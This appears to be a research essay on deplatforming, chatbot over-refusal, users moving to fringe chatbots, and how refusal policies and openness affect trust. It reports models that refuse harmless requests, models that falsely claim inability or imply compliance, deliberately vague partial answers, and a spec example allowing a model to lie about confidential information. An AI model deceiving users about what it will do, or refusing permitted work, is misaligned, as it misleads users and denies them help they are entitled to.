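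Looser rules don't always lead to more abuse, though. People with accounts on both Twitter and the lightly moderated Gettr were more toxic on Twitter. *The Great Ban* (2024) attributes this to fringe sites having fewer political opponents to insult. Looser rules also can't easily explain the rise Mitts found, because everyone in her comparison was already posting on Gab under the same rules.

### New company

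In Mitts's matched comparison, the rise in hate speech became statistically significant only after a week. She suggests that users may radicalise gradually as they spend time among extremists on a fringe site, but says she didn't investigate the cause. The evidence for a gradual effect is very weak, because the first-day estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than the 30-day figure. When she looked at suspended users alone, without their matches, the rise was largest on the first day.

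The two Voat communities allow a rough test of whether people become more toxic mainly by joining an established extreme community. According to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), Voat was tiny and had no active community when Reddit banned FatPeopleHate in 2015. By the time Reddit banned the QAnon forums in 2018, Voat had grown considerably and already had several QAnon communities. Toxicity roughly doubled in both groups, whereas the QAnon members should have changed much more if joining an established community were the main cause. The newcomers could still have encouraged one another, with no other Reddit users around to object.

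### Grievance at the ban

Many people resent being banned. Mitts and Snyder found that suspended users were more than twice as likely as before to complain about moderation and accuse Twitter of liberal bias. Ali and colleagues found that the most toxic Gab posts in their data expressed hatred of Twitter. Some of the measured rise in toxicity may therefore be anger at a company rather than more extreme views of politics or minorities.

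Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which only 29 percent of Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed expressed resentment. In the same survey, 37 percent didn't know why their posts had been removed, and 18 percent thought the removal was justified.

A grievance might also make people more receptive to those they meet after a ban. In *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of Mitts's book on 114 militant and hate organisations, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) describes the argument that bans push resentful people onto less regulated sites, where extremists use the resentment to recruit them. If so, the grievance and the new contacts act together, and a study that attributed the whole change to one of them would be misleading. Olaizola Rosenblat also asks whether enforcing the same rules on every site would leave extremists with fewer places to go but give their audience a stronger sense of persecution.

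### Whether any study isolates grievance

None of these studies isolates the effect of a grievance on banned people. Mitts comes closest, because she holds the site and its rules constant. But suspended users lost access to Twitter as well as gaining a grievance, so they probably spent more time on Gab. Mekacher and colleagues likewise found that banned users were the more active group on Gettr. Extra time on Gab could expose suspended users to people with more extreme views, whether or not they felt wronged.

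The two studies of people who stayed on Twitter avoid this problem, since their subjects could resent the bans without leaving the platform. Hateful language among the Proud Boys' followers didn't detectably rise, and the jump after the Capitol attack faded within weeks. These results suggest that other people's bans provoke at most a short-lived reaction in the average bystander. But an average can hide a dangerous minority. *The Great Ban* cites research on Twitter's removal of several toxic influencers and notes that their supporters generally became less active and less toxic, but a fraction became much more so.

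A platform could use short suspensions to test directly whether grievance makes people more extreme. Suppose its moderators are undecided about 2,000 accounts that have posted borderline material, and it suspends a random half of them for a day. The next day, all 2,000 people would be back on the same site with the same rules and much the same contacts, so any lasting difference between the two groups must come from the suspension. Some people would become more careful for fear of a longer ban, which could hide their anger. The platform could therefore give a random half of the suspended users a full explanation and a quick appeal. If they were less hostile afterwards than those who got a stock notice, the most likely reason for the difference would be a sense of unfair treatment.

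### A harder core and a smaller public

Even if bans make some people more extreme, fewer people see what they write. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the former Twitter users had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab. If someone with those averages tripled their hateful posts after moving to Gab, followers' total views of those posts would still fall by 94 percent, assuming every follower saw every post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the wider public tends to lose interest in influencers after they are banned.

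When a Reddit community moves to its own website, the members who follow don't always become more extreme. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examines two such moves, by r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, and r/Incels, a forum for men who resent their lack of sexual partners. It reports that both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving, but only the members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

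Whether a smaller but more extreme audience is an improvement depends on the harm. False claims about vaccines do most of their damage by reaching many people, so a ban that shrinks the audience probably helps even if the remaining followers become more fanatical. But violence can come from a handful of people. Jeremy Blackburn, who worked with Ali on the Gab study, points out in Neuroscience News' *Users Banned From Social Platforms Go Elsewhere With Increased Toxicity* that the most committed followers are the most likely to move with a banned person, and that much of the planning for the Capitol attack took place on Parler. A small group on an obscure site may also be harder for the police to watch.

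## Whether findings about bans apply to refused answers

Losing one answer is much less serious than losing an account, so most effects found in studies of bans should be weaker after a refusal. But some features of refusals help a person who wants to spread a grievance.

### How a refusal differs from a ban

The table gives the likely effect of each difference, compared with a ban. These are predictions, because nobody has tested them on refused users.

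| How a refusal differs | Grievance | Migration | Radicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user loses one answer but keeps the account and any social ties | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| The user can rephrase the request or ask another chatbot | Weaker | More visits elsewhere, fewer lasting moves | Weaker |
| Nobody else sees the refusal unless the user posts it | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| The user still has followers to show it to | Stronger | Slightly stronger | Unclear |
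| Thousands of people can get refusals at no cost | Stronger | Slightly stronger | Unclear |
| A rival chatbot usually has no community to join | Little effect | Weaker | Unclear |

The size of the loss probably matters most. A banned user may lose years of posts and daily contact with friends, whereas a refused user can often get the answer by asking again. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, nearly all that first declined a question answered it after one or two more requests.

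Refusals also affect different people than bans do. Twitter banned many people for what they had posted, so a lot of them already held strong views. Over-refusal affects people with harmless requests too, and they have less reason to want a fringe service.

A campaigner may still benefit more from a refusal than from a ban. A ban removes the audience that would have heard the complaint, but after a refusal the campaigner can show the screenshot to all their existing followers and provoke another refusal the next day. A refusal also doesn't cause the long decline in attention that leaves most influencers worse off after a ban.

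Even if each refusal has a tiny effect, refusals could move more people in total than bans do. If a platform bans 1,000 people and 30 percent of them move to a fringe site, that is 300 people. If a chatbot refuses a million people and one in a thousand moves, that is 1,000. A survey of 400 refused users would most likely include no one who moved.

The effect on radicalisation is hardest to predict because the destinations differ so much. People who moved to Gab or Voat met other users who shared their views. A person using a fringe chatbot is usually alone with it, so no other user can recruit them, but nobody is there to disagree with them either.

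### Chatbots sold as free of liberal bias

Americans who think ChatGPT is biased have several alternatives. In January 2023 Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, wrote that every language model he had worked with was skewed towards a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology. Gab later released its own chatbots, including Arya. In August 2025 Trump's social media company launched Truth Search AI, a search tool that runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reported that its results may come from only a few outlets. Musk has advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least compromised by liberal dogma, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

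Not all of these products have the politics their marketing implies. Brookings gave each chatbot two quizzes, the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. It asked each question three times, each in a new conversation, and entered the most common answer.

| Chatbot | Political Compass Test | Pew quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | Most conservative of the seven | "Faith and flag conservative", the position furthest right |
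| Grok | Further right than in earlier tests | "Establishment liberal" |
| Truth Search | Liberal on social and economic questions | "Outsider left" |

Arya was conservative but erratic. Its answers varied between attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions, and it sometimes jumbled the letters of the option it chose. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. In a later Washington Post test, half of Arya's answers made only left-leaning arguments, which suggests that its conservatism depends on the form of the question.

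Truth Search cited the same few outlets whatever Brookings asked, often citing articles that had little to do with the question. Its answers still leaned left. Its operator seems to have changed the sources much more than the model.

Changes to Grok show how hard it is to move a model's politics in one direction. In July 2025 it named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day's version named low birth rates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times comparison of Grok's versions, which found that by 11 July more than half of its answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues.

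A separate test measured something closer to extremism than to a political lean. For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) sent ten chatbots prompts that expressed antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. The prompts ranged from a newcomer's leading questions to requests for advice on taking action. The researchers rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, meaning they could contribute to radicalisation. They gave the same rating to about one in 30 responses from the nine mainstream chatbots, which included Grok.

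Arya therefore fits the fourth premise's description of a less guarded system much better than Truth Search does. We don't know how its answers affect people, because the prompts came from researchers rather than from users expressing their own views. The experiment on economic beliefs showed that chatbots can change minds, but there ChatGPT argued against what people believed. Arya more often endorsed the conspiracy theories in the prompts, which might make people more certain of views they already hold.

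### How many people use them

Few people seem to use the most extreme of these products. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44 percent of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude. The results don't include Arya or Truth Search. Torba claimed in early 2024 that Gab's AI service was gaining 100,000 users a week, but he offered no evidence beyond his word as chief executive, according to a WIRED article reproduced on downes.ca.

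Posts on X provide a rough comparison. *Gab AI*, by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism, counted more than 92,000 posts tagging Gab's chatbot in the few weeks after it began answering the public there in July 2025. Grok had been tagged in over 44 million since March. The gap is very large, even considering that Grok had several more months and belongs to the company that owns X.

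Usage figures also miss people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Some of these models have few restrictions. No company can suspend these users, and researchers cannot easily count them.

### Why people switch chatbots

Refusals annoy people. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 answers about what frustrated people most, 26 (15 percent) were about censorship, a category that covered refusals and blocks on creative writing. Only invented facts drew more complaints. Grok users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5, although only 26 people gave a rating.

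However, only six of the people surveyed had switched to Grok as their main chatbot, compared with 21 to Gemini and 14 to Claude, even though complaints of censorship were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly from technology forums, so these numbers don't measure how common switching is among the public.

Larger surveys also show people moving between mainstream products. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports YouGov polling of recent US users of generative AI. Between February and July 2026, the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points, while Gemini gained 6.8 and Copilot gained 3. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* describes another YouGov survey, in which Claude had the highest satisfaction score and Grok was near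 the bottom. If refusals were a leading reason to switch, one would expect Grok to do better.

In early 2026 many people even switched from ChatGPT to Claude because Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Hours after that refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Claude then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US ranking of free apps. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that users gave political and ethical reasons for the move. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped by more than 295 percent in March, but without the usual number of uninstalls we can't tell how many people left. Restrictions on what a chatbot will write played a smaller part. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) mentions the feeling that "every request gets a disclaimer",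 along with wordiness and flattery, as a reason someone might want to try another product.

The most direct evidence that restrictions can drive people away comes from people in close relationships with a chatbot. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Many had bonded with a companion on GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 in August 2025. These users found the new model colder and its safety measures more intrusive, and some described their companion as "censored" or "lobotomized".

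Some participants reworded their messages to avoid refusals. Others "ported" the companion, recreating its personality and memories on another system, such as Claude, Gemini, Grok or a model on their own computer. A few praised Grok for having fewer safety restrictions, but its "frat-boy" manner often put people off.

These people believed they were losing a partner, which is closer to losing friends through a ban than to being refused a poem. Lee and colleagues can't separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the new model's personality. Because they recruited from communities that exchange advice on porting, their study shows that some people move when a restriction spoils something they value, but not how many. The study wasn't about politics, so it can't show whether those who moved became more extreme.

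### When an AI company suspends an account

Account suspensions are the closest thing in AI to deplatforming, and they have become common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) listed 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and its July update listed 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Many of these bans may be unrelated to users' opinions. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives several grounds for a ban, including opening an account from a country where the company doesn't offer Claude.

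A user suspended from an AI service loses a tool, which can be serious for someone who relies on it for work, but doesn't lose an audience. Users Anthropic bans for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data, while Twitter's banned users had no comparable way to take their followers with them.

Suspensions have already prompted an organised campaign, No AI Lockout. It cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when users filed about 52,000 appeals and the company reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3 percent of appeals. So few reversals could mean most bans were correct or that the reviews were poor. The campaign argues that a public post can sometimes make a company review a ban again, which gives suspended users a practical reason to post, whatever their politics.

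People can fake a suspension too. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* reports that a viral post on X appeared to show Claude telling a user that they had been banned and reported to the authorities. Anthropic said the message wasn't real.

A suspension may also fail to keep the person off the service. In June 2025 OpenAI deactivated the account of someone who, eight months later, carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The person opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, although it had a system for detecting returning violators.

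The case shows that someone can get round a ban, but it doesn't show that the ban made them more dangerous. It does support Dukić and colleagues' warning that ending a high-risk user's access without any further intervention can amount to "harm deferral", because the user can go to another chatbot. They tested chatbots and did not follow users, so they can't say how often this happens.

### Which findings carry over

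The Gettr study is probably the best guide to what users do after a refusal. People who still had Twitter accounts used Gettr as a secondary site, and refused users likewise still have their original chatbot. Most active users already have a second one. Of the people who gave Awan and colleagues full details, 82 percent used at least two. After a refusal, they can take that question to Grok and return to ChatGPT for the next.

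Parler users made up for losing the site by visiting other fringe sites more, but that finding doesn't apply to a single refusal. It might apply if a company withdrew a whole service or a feature that people depended on, as the porting of AI companions suggests. It may also apply to suspended users, who have to go elsewhere or open a new account to keep using a chatbot, but nobody has published data on where they go.

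The rise in hateful posts among suspended Twitter users on Gab is a poor basis for predicting the effects of refusals. Those users had lost an account, whereas a refusal leaves a person's contacts and habits unchanged. Repeated refusals could slowly push some people towards a system like Arya, and its answers could then make them more extreme, but no study has tested either step.

AI companies could test the first step with data they already have. Models answer some borderline requests on one attempt and refuse them on the next, so chance decides which users get a refusal. A company could take 100,000 people who sent such requests and compare those who were refused with those who got an answer. If 10 percent of the answered group and 11 percent of the refused group had stopped using the chatbot a month later, refusals would have driven away about one refused user in a hundred. To learn whether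 those people went to Gemini, to Arya or back to a search engine, researchers would need browsing records like the ones used to study Parler.

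## How refusals can be designed against provocation

Developers can't stop people from looking for refusals, but they can decide how often a model refuses, what reason it gives, whether it declines all or part of a request, whether it offers an alternative, and whether it treats matching requests the same way. Researchers have tested the first four choices on users. They mostly asked how people felt about a reply, not whether they would post it, so the results are better evidence of which refusals annoy users than of which ones people would publicize as proof of bias.

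### How often to refuse

Users strongly prefer answers over refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 contests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. Ethical refusals won only 4 percent of the time when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

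People were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly bad. Ethical refusals won 15 to 17 percent of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as hateful or illegal. But the tool flagged only 30 percent of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and refusals of these unflagged prompts won just 7 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the site's visitors may not be typical users, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

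Changing the examples a model learns from can reduce over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained small open models on replies that gave reasons for declining but left out stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". These models answered more harmless but dangerous-looking requests than models trained with the stock phrases.

Refusing fewer harmless prompts would help ordinary users more than it would hinder a provocateur. If Anthropic cut Opus 5's over-refusal rate on Claude.ai to a tenth of its measured level, someone would need about 2,100 harmless prompts on average to get one refusal, instead of about 210. Sending that many is tedious by hand but easy with a script, so determined people will still find refusals to post.

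### What reason to give

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal and found that people rated brief, unexplained ones as the most frustrating and least useful. They generally appreciated refusals that redirected them to something else.

Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with replies that were correct, invented or, in most groups, sometimes refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5:

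| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction with unexplained refusals | With explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the second row could be due to chance. Even in the first row, an explained refusal scored below 2 out of 5. But participants' overall opinion of the system didn't differ detectably between the groups, including the group that saw no refusals. A few refusals in one session may annoy people without changing what they think of the product.

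These refusals concerned missing knowledge. The system explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information, and the researchers left out political questions. Being told that a chatbot doesn't know something is very different from being told that it won't write a poem about your senator. Even the refusals that the study called "rare" made up 11 percent of replies, more than 20 times the rate of over-refusals on Claude.ai. Ordinary users are thus closer to the group that explanations helped, while a provocateur who hunts for refusals may see as many as the other group did.

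The reason a refusal gives also matters. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by whether they cited inability, company policy, ethics or nothing. Most models mainly cited ethics, which puts the blame on the user. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, the share of OpenAI's refusals that included an apology fell from 94 to 4 percent, while the share that called the request wrong rose from 4 to 61 percent and the share that offered an alternative rose from 4 to 85 percent. The newer refusals are therefore more useful but more judgemental. However, Zappavigna (2025) found in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* that refusals with an apology can still moralise.

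Few people will object if a chatbot calls a bomb plot wrong, but if it condemns a political joke in the same tone, it insults the user and gives a provocateur a good quotation. When ChatGPT refused to praise Trump in 2023, it mentioned "divisive and controversial" actions, so critics could quote its opinion of him as well as the refusal.

When a model falsely claims it can't do a task, the excuse is easy to expose, as The College Fix found when ChatGPT said it was unable to write about Biden and then did so. Developers may still be tempted to use such excuses, because refusals on technical grounds won 16 percent of their contests in Pasch's data, twice the rate of ethical refusals.

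A model's stated reason for refusing is often unreliable, so it is safer for the model to describe what it left out, for example that a poem contains no jokes about a politician's illness. Readers can check that description against the poem, and critics can check whether the model also leaves out such jokes in a poem about the politician's rival.

### Declining only part of a request

A partial answer annoys people less than a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 Americans questions to ask a chatbot and motives for asking them. The motive for requesting classic jokes, for instance, might be to compile a coffee-table book or to find material to offend people. Each participant then judged eight replies, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer.

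Participants liked full answers best, even when they had been assigned a malicious motive. Partial answers lowered their opinion less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals that gave an explanation or redirected the user to a safer topic fell in between. The researchers also found that six reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest. This may explain why chatbots rarely gave them.

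However, these partial answers were deceptive. Zheng and colleagues define them as replies that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague, without disclosing any refusal. A provocateur who discovered this could accuse the company of secretly withholding information. That accusation would be true, and worse than one of refusing openly. The risk is real, since Dai and colleagues found that newer models sometimes give replies that falsely suggest they have complied. Anthropic apologised for its handling of hidden safeguards on Fable 5.

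A partial answer should therefore admit that it is partial. Users may be less satisfied with such an answer, because people rated open redirection below disguised vagueness. But the study didn't measure how people feel when they later learn that an answer was vague on purpose, and they would probably be angrier than if the chatbot had said so at the start.

### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that encourages openly partial answers, and used it in both the reasoning and chat models of GPT-5. The older method trained models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, while the new one trains them based on whether the answer itself is safe.

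*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses two requests for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance to illustrate the problem. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other begins "Tell me how to light". OpenAI's older model o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second.

During the new training, each answer to a safety-related request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The model's reward is *h* × *s*. Suppose a dangerous request gets three possible replies:

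| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model learns to prefer the third reply because the helpfulness score is higher for replies with clear reasons and useful alternatives. When GPT-5 got the engineering version of the firework request, it declined to give the figures, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the policy still calls for the model to refuse, even when the request is for general information it could otherwise give.

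To compare safe-completion training with refusal training, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method. Outside reviewers compared the models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers used their own judgement of safety rather than the company's rules.

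Later research suggests that general answers are not always safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Many models that were fairly safe on average failed on at least one version of the same task, and small changes in wording could make a safe answer unsafe. General answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe because they still revealed weak points or useful strategies. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and a constructive alternative.

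Safe completions should make provocation somewhat harder. A reply that contains useful information is less striking in a screenshot than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a model that judges its own output should depend less on the exact wording of the prompt. But the reward, *h* × *s*, scores each answer separately, so a model could earn high scores for both a harsh poem about one politician and a gentle one about a rival. Developers have to test separately whether the model treats both politicians alike, with paired prompts like those in Anthropic's evaluation of political bias.

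### Two satirical poems under four policies

Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about each of two rival senators, Ash and Birch, using 100 differently worded pairs of requests. The developer could tell the model to write both poems, decline both, write both within the same limits, or decide case by case.

Suppose a model breaks a fixed rule 2 percent of the time, at random. Whether the rule is to answer or to decline, the chance that the model writes only one poem of a pair is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4 percent. If a model instead decides case by case and declines 20 percent of the requests, without favouring either senator, that chance is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent.

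| Policy | Pairs with only one poem, out of 100 | What a provocateur could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Write both | 4 | A rare one-sided refusal, or a harsh poem about their own senator |
| Decline both | 4 | A refusal from almost any attempt, or a rare one-sided answer |
| Write both within limits | 4 | A refusal of a request that breaks a limit, or a pair in which one poem is gentler |
| Decide case by case | 32 | One-sided refusals from about a third of the pairs |

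Writing both poems works better than a nervous company might expect. Ash's supporters can post the poem that mocks her as evidence of bias, but anyone can reply with the one about Birch. The main drawback is that some poems will be cruel or defamatory.

Declining both requests is the easiest policy to exploit, even though it looks cautious. Supporters of either senator can get a genuine refusal whenever they want one and present it as protection for the other side. The model can also slip and answer one of the requests, which produces the same one-sided evidence as a slip by a model that answers. People who only wanted a poem don't get one. Even perfect consistency wouldn't guarantee that a company avoids complaints, since Microsoft got a letter from Missouri although Copilot had refused to rank any president.

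With limits, the model might mock the senators' votes and speeches but not their illnesses, children or unproven crimes. A provocateur could ask for jokes about Birch's cancer and post the refusal. Most readers who saw the request would probably understand why the model refused, and a sceptic could check that it protects Ash in the same way. The same limits can still produce different poems without bias. If Ash has a fraud conviction and Birch doesn't, only Ash's poem can mention fraud.

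A model that decides case by case can handle situations that the rule writers didn't foresee, such as the murder of one of the senators last week. But it produces eight times as many one-sided results as the fixed rules, even though it has no political preference. The developer also can't point to a rule that explains any of them.

Writing both poems within the same limits is the best of the four policies. It serves the person who wants satire and gives critics a clear standard to test. The developer could keep case-by-case judgement for rare events like the murder. It should also compare how harsh the poems are, because a model that never refuses can still treat one side more gently.

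### When a request is dangerous

Satire is an easy case because a bad poem does little harm. Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot for laboratory steps to make a coronavirus spread more easily between people, arguing that the steps would prove COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The chatbot refuses, and the person posts the refusal as evidence of a cover-up.

The company should keep the refusal even if the post might spread widely. Suppose that one in ten million answers to such requests led to an outbreak that killed a million people. Each answer would then cause 0.1 deaths on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tiny chance of catastrophe can outweigh near-certain embarrassment. The company can also regain lost trust, but it has no way to retrieve instructions that someone has copied.

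User satisfaction is an equally poor guide here. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. People in Nahar and colleagues' study were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones. The researchers conclude that dissatisfaction alone does not justify relaxing a refusal policy.

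The chatbot can still answer the political part of the request by setting out the evidence for and against a laboratory origin, and decline only the experimental steps. Anyone who posts the full reply then shows the chatbot discussing the subject it is supposedly hiding. The chatbot has to do this carefully, because Uppaal and colleagues found that models were among the least consistent on tasks involving dangerous substances and biological agents. Explaining how investigators trace the origin of an outbreak would be safer than giving a simplified account of how to alter a virus.

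Fear of bad publicity can also lead a company to make its chatbot refuse too much. An offensive joke or bad advice can embarrass the company as badly as a refusal can, and the easiest protection is to have the chatbot avoid the whole subject. The people this hurts may never post about it, so a company that counted only viral screenshots would miss them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes people who turned to chatbots for mental-health support and felt abandoned when the chatbot refused.

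### Whether fixing faults rewards provocation

One objection is that developers shouldn't give in to provocation. If a developer changes its model after every viral refusal, people will learn that provocation works and do more of it, and the best-organised side will get the most changes.

The objection is right about incentives, but it doesn't justify leaving a fault in place. Someone who was refused a harmless poem has a fair complaint, even if an activist publicised the problem first. Keeping the error to frustrate the activist would harm other users, and the activist could still post the refusal again.

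However, a company that fixes wrongful refusals one complaint at a time can make an even-handed model biased. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2 percent of requests from supporters of each of two parties, but only party A's supporters post their refusals. The company corrects the cases it sees, which halves the rate for A's supporters to 1 percent. The model now wrongly refuses B's supporters twice as often as A's.

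To avoid this, when a refusal goes viral, the company should run repeated paired prompts and look for the cause. If it finds a fault, it should fix it for everyone affected. If the model treats both sides alike and the refusal follows a sound rule, the company should leave the model alone, however many people shared the screenshot. Provocateurs would then get changes only when they had found real faults.

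If a company fixes a viral failure overnight but leaves a private report unanswered for months, even people with no political motive have a reason to post failures publicly. The company could remove much of that reason by putting both kinds of report in one queue and ranking them by how much harm the fault does and how many users it affects.

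## What openness about the rules can do for trust

A company that fixes wrongful refusals fairly will get little credit if outsiders cannot see what it fixed or why. The usual remedy is openness, which can mean any of four practices. A company can publish the rules it wants its models to follow, explain a refusal to the person who got it, publish statistics on how often its models refuse, or let outsiders run their own tests.

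| Kind of openness | What it could prevent | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Readers assume that a refusal reflects a secret political rule | Whether the model follows the rules |
| Explained refusals | The refused person feels wronged | Whether other people get the same treatment |
| Refusal statistics | Readers overestimate how common or one-sided refusals are | Whether the company counted honestly |
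| Outside tests | Readers and officials rely on screenshots for lack of anything better | What the company intended |

Openness about the rules mainly affects what audiences conclude from a refusal and how angry they get. It doesn't stop people from seeking refusals, and it doesn't directly affect whether people move to another chatbot or become more extreme.

Published statistics can make a screenshot much less persuasive. Suppose a company publishes a large paired test that found equal treatment of two parties, and a reader who believes the result puts the chance of bias at 5 percent. In the earlier example, a one-sided refusal picked from 100 hidden attempts had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it should raise this reader's estimate only to about 6 percent. But a reader who distrusts the company will also distrust its test, and only results from outsiders can help persuade that reader.

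### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is detailed enough that a reader can often work out whether a political refusal was a mistake. In the version of 27 October 2025, since revised, OpenAI (2025) calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". By default, its models should describe the significant views on a contested question fairly, but they should argue for one side if asked. In one of the spec's paired examples of good and bad replies, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model should write one that also mentions the millions of deaths, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

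The main political limit is on targeting, and it applies whichever politician benefits. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it may not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or an advert aimed at the fears of one age group.

These rules would have helped in the dispute over the Trump and Biden poems. A model that is allowed to write a campaign speech for any candidate has no obvious reason to refuse a flattering poem about one. If ChatGPT refused today, OpenAI could hardly defend the refusal as policy. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

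OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. If someone leaked a system message that did so, critics would have evidence of intent, which refusals alone can't provide. But the promise doesn't bind other companies that build on OpenAI's models. Under the Spec, such a company may instruct its chatbot to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction.

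Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read and concedes that the document favours precision over accessibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its rule that Claude should make clear to users when it isn't helping, but doesn't have to share its reasons if it thinks it prudent not to. Anthropic compares this to being a "transparent conscientious objector".

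Some of OpenAI's published rules are less reassuring. Under the October 2025 version, a model may lie as a last resort to protect information that OpenAI or a developer has explicitly marked confidential. In one example, a user describes how to combine certain chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for the mixture. The mixture is a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model doesn't know of any. OpenAI reasons that if the model refused only when a guess was correct, each refusal would confirm the guess. The company expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use, but a critic can still fairly cite this exception when OpenAI asks the public to believe what its models say about themselves.

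### Monitoring refusals from outside

Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, so someone still has to check what the models do. Dai and colleagues do this from outside the companies with a system called AI Watchman. About every two weeks, it sends each model the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and posts the results on a public website, where anyone can look up a page and read the model's reply. The researchers use a fixed version of each page, so edits to an article can't cause new refusals.

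The results don't fit a simple pattern of political favouritism. GPT-4.1 refused US political figures more than any other category, and within that category it refused Joe Biden's pages more than Donald Trump's. The pages differ in length and content, so this isn't evidence of bias against Biden, but a Democrat looking for a grievance could have used these results as easily as a Republican.

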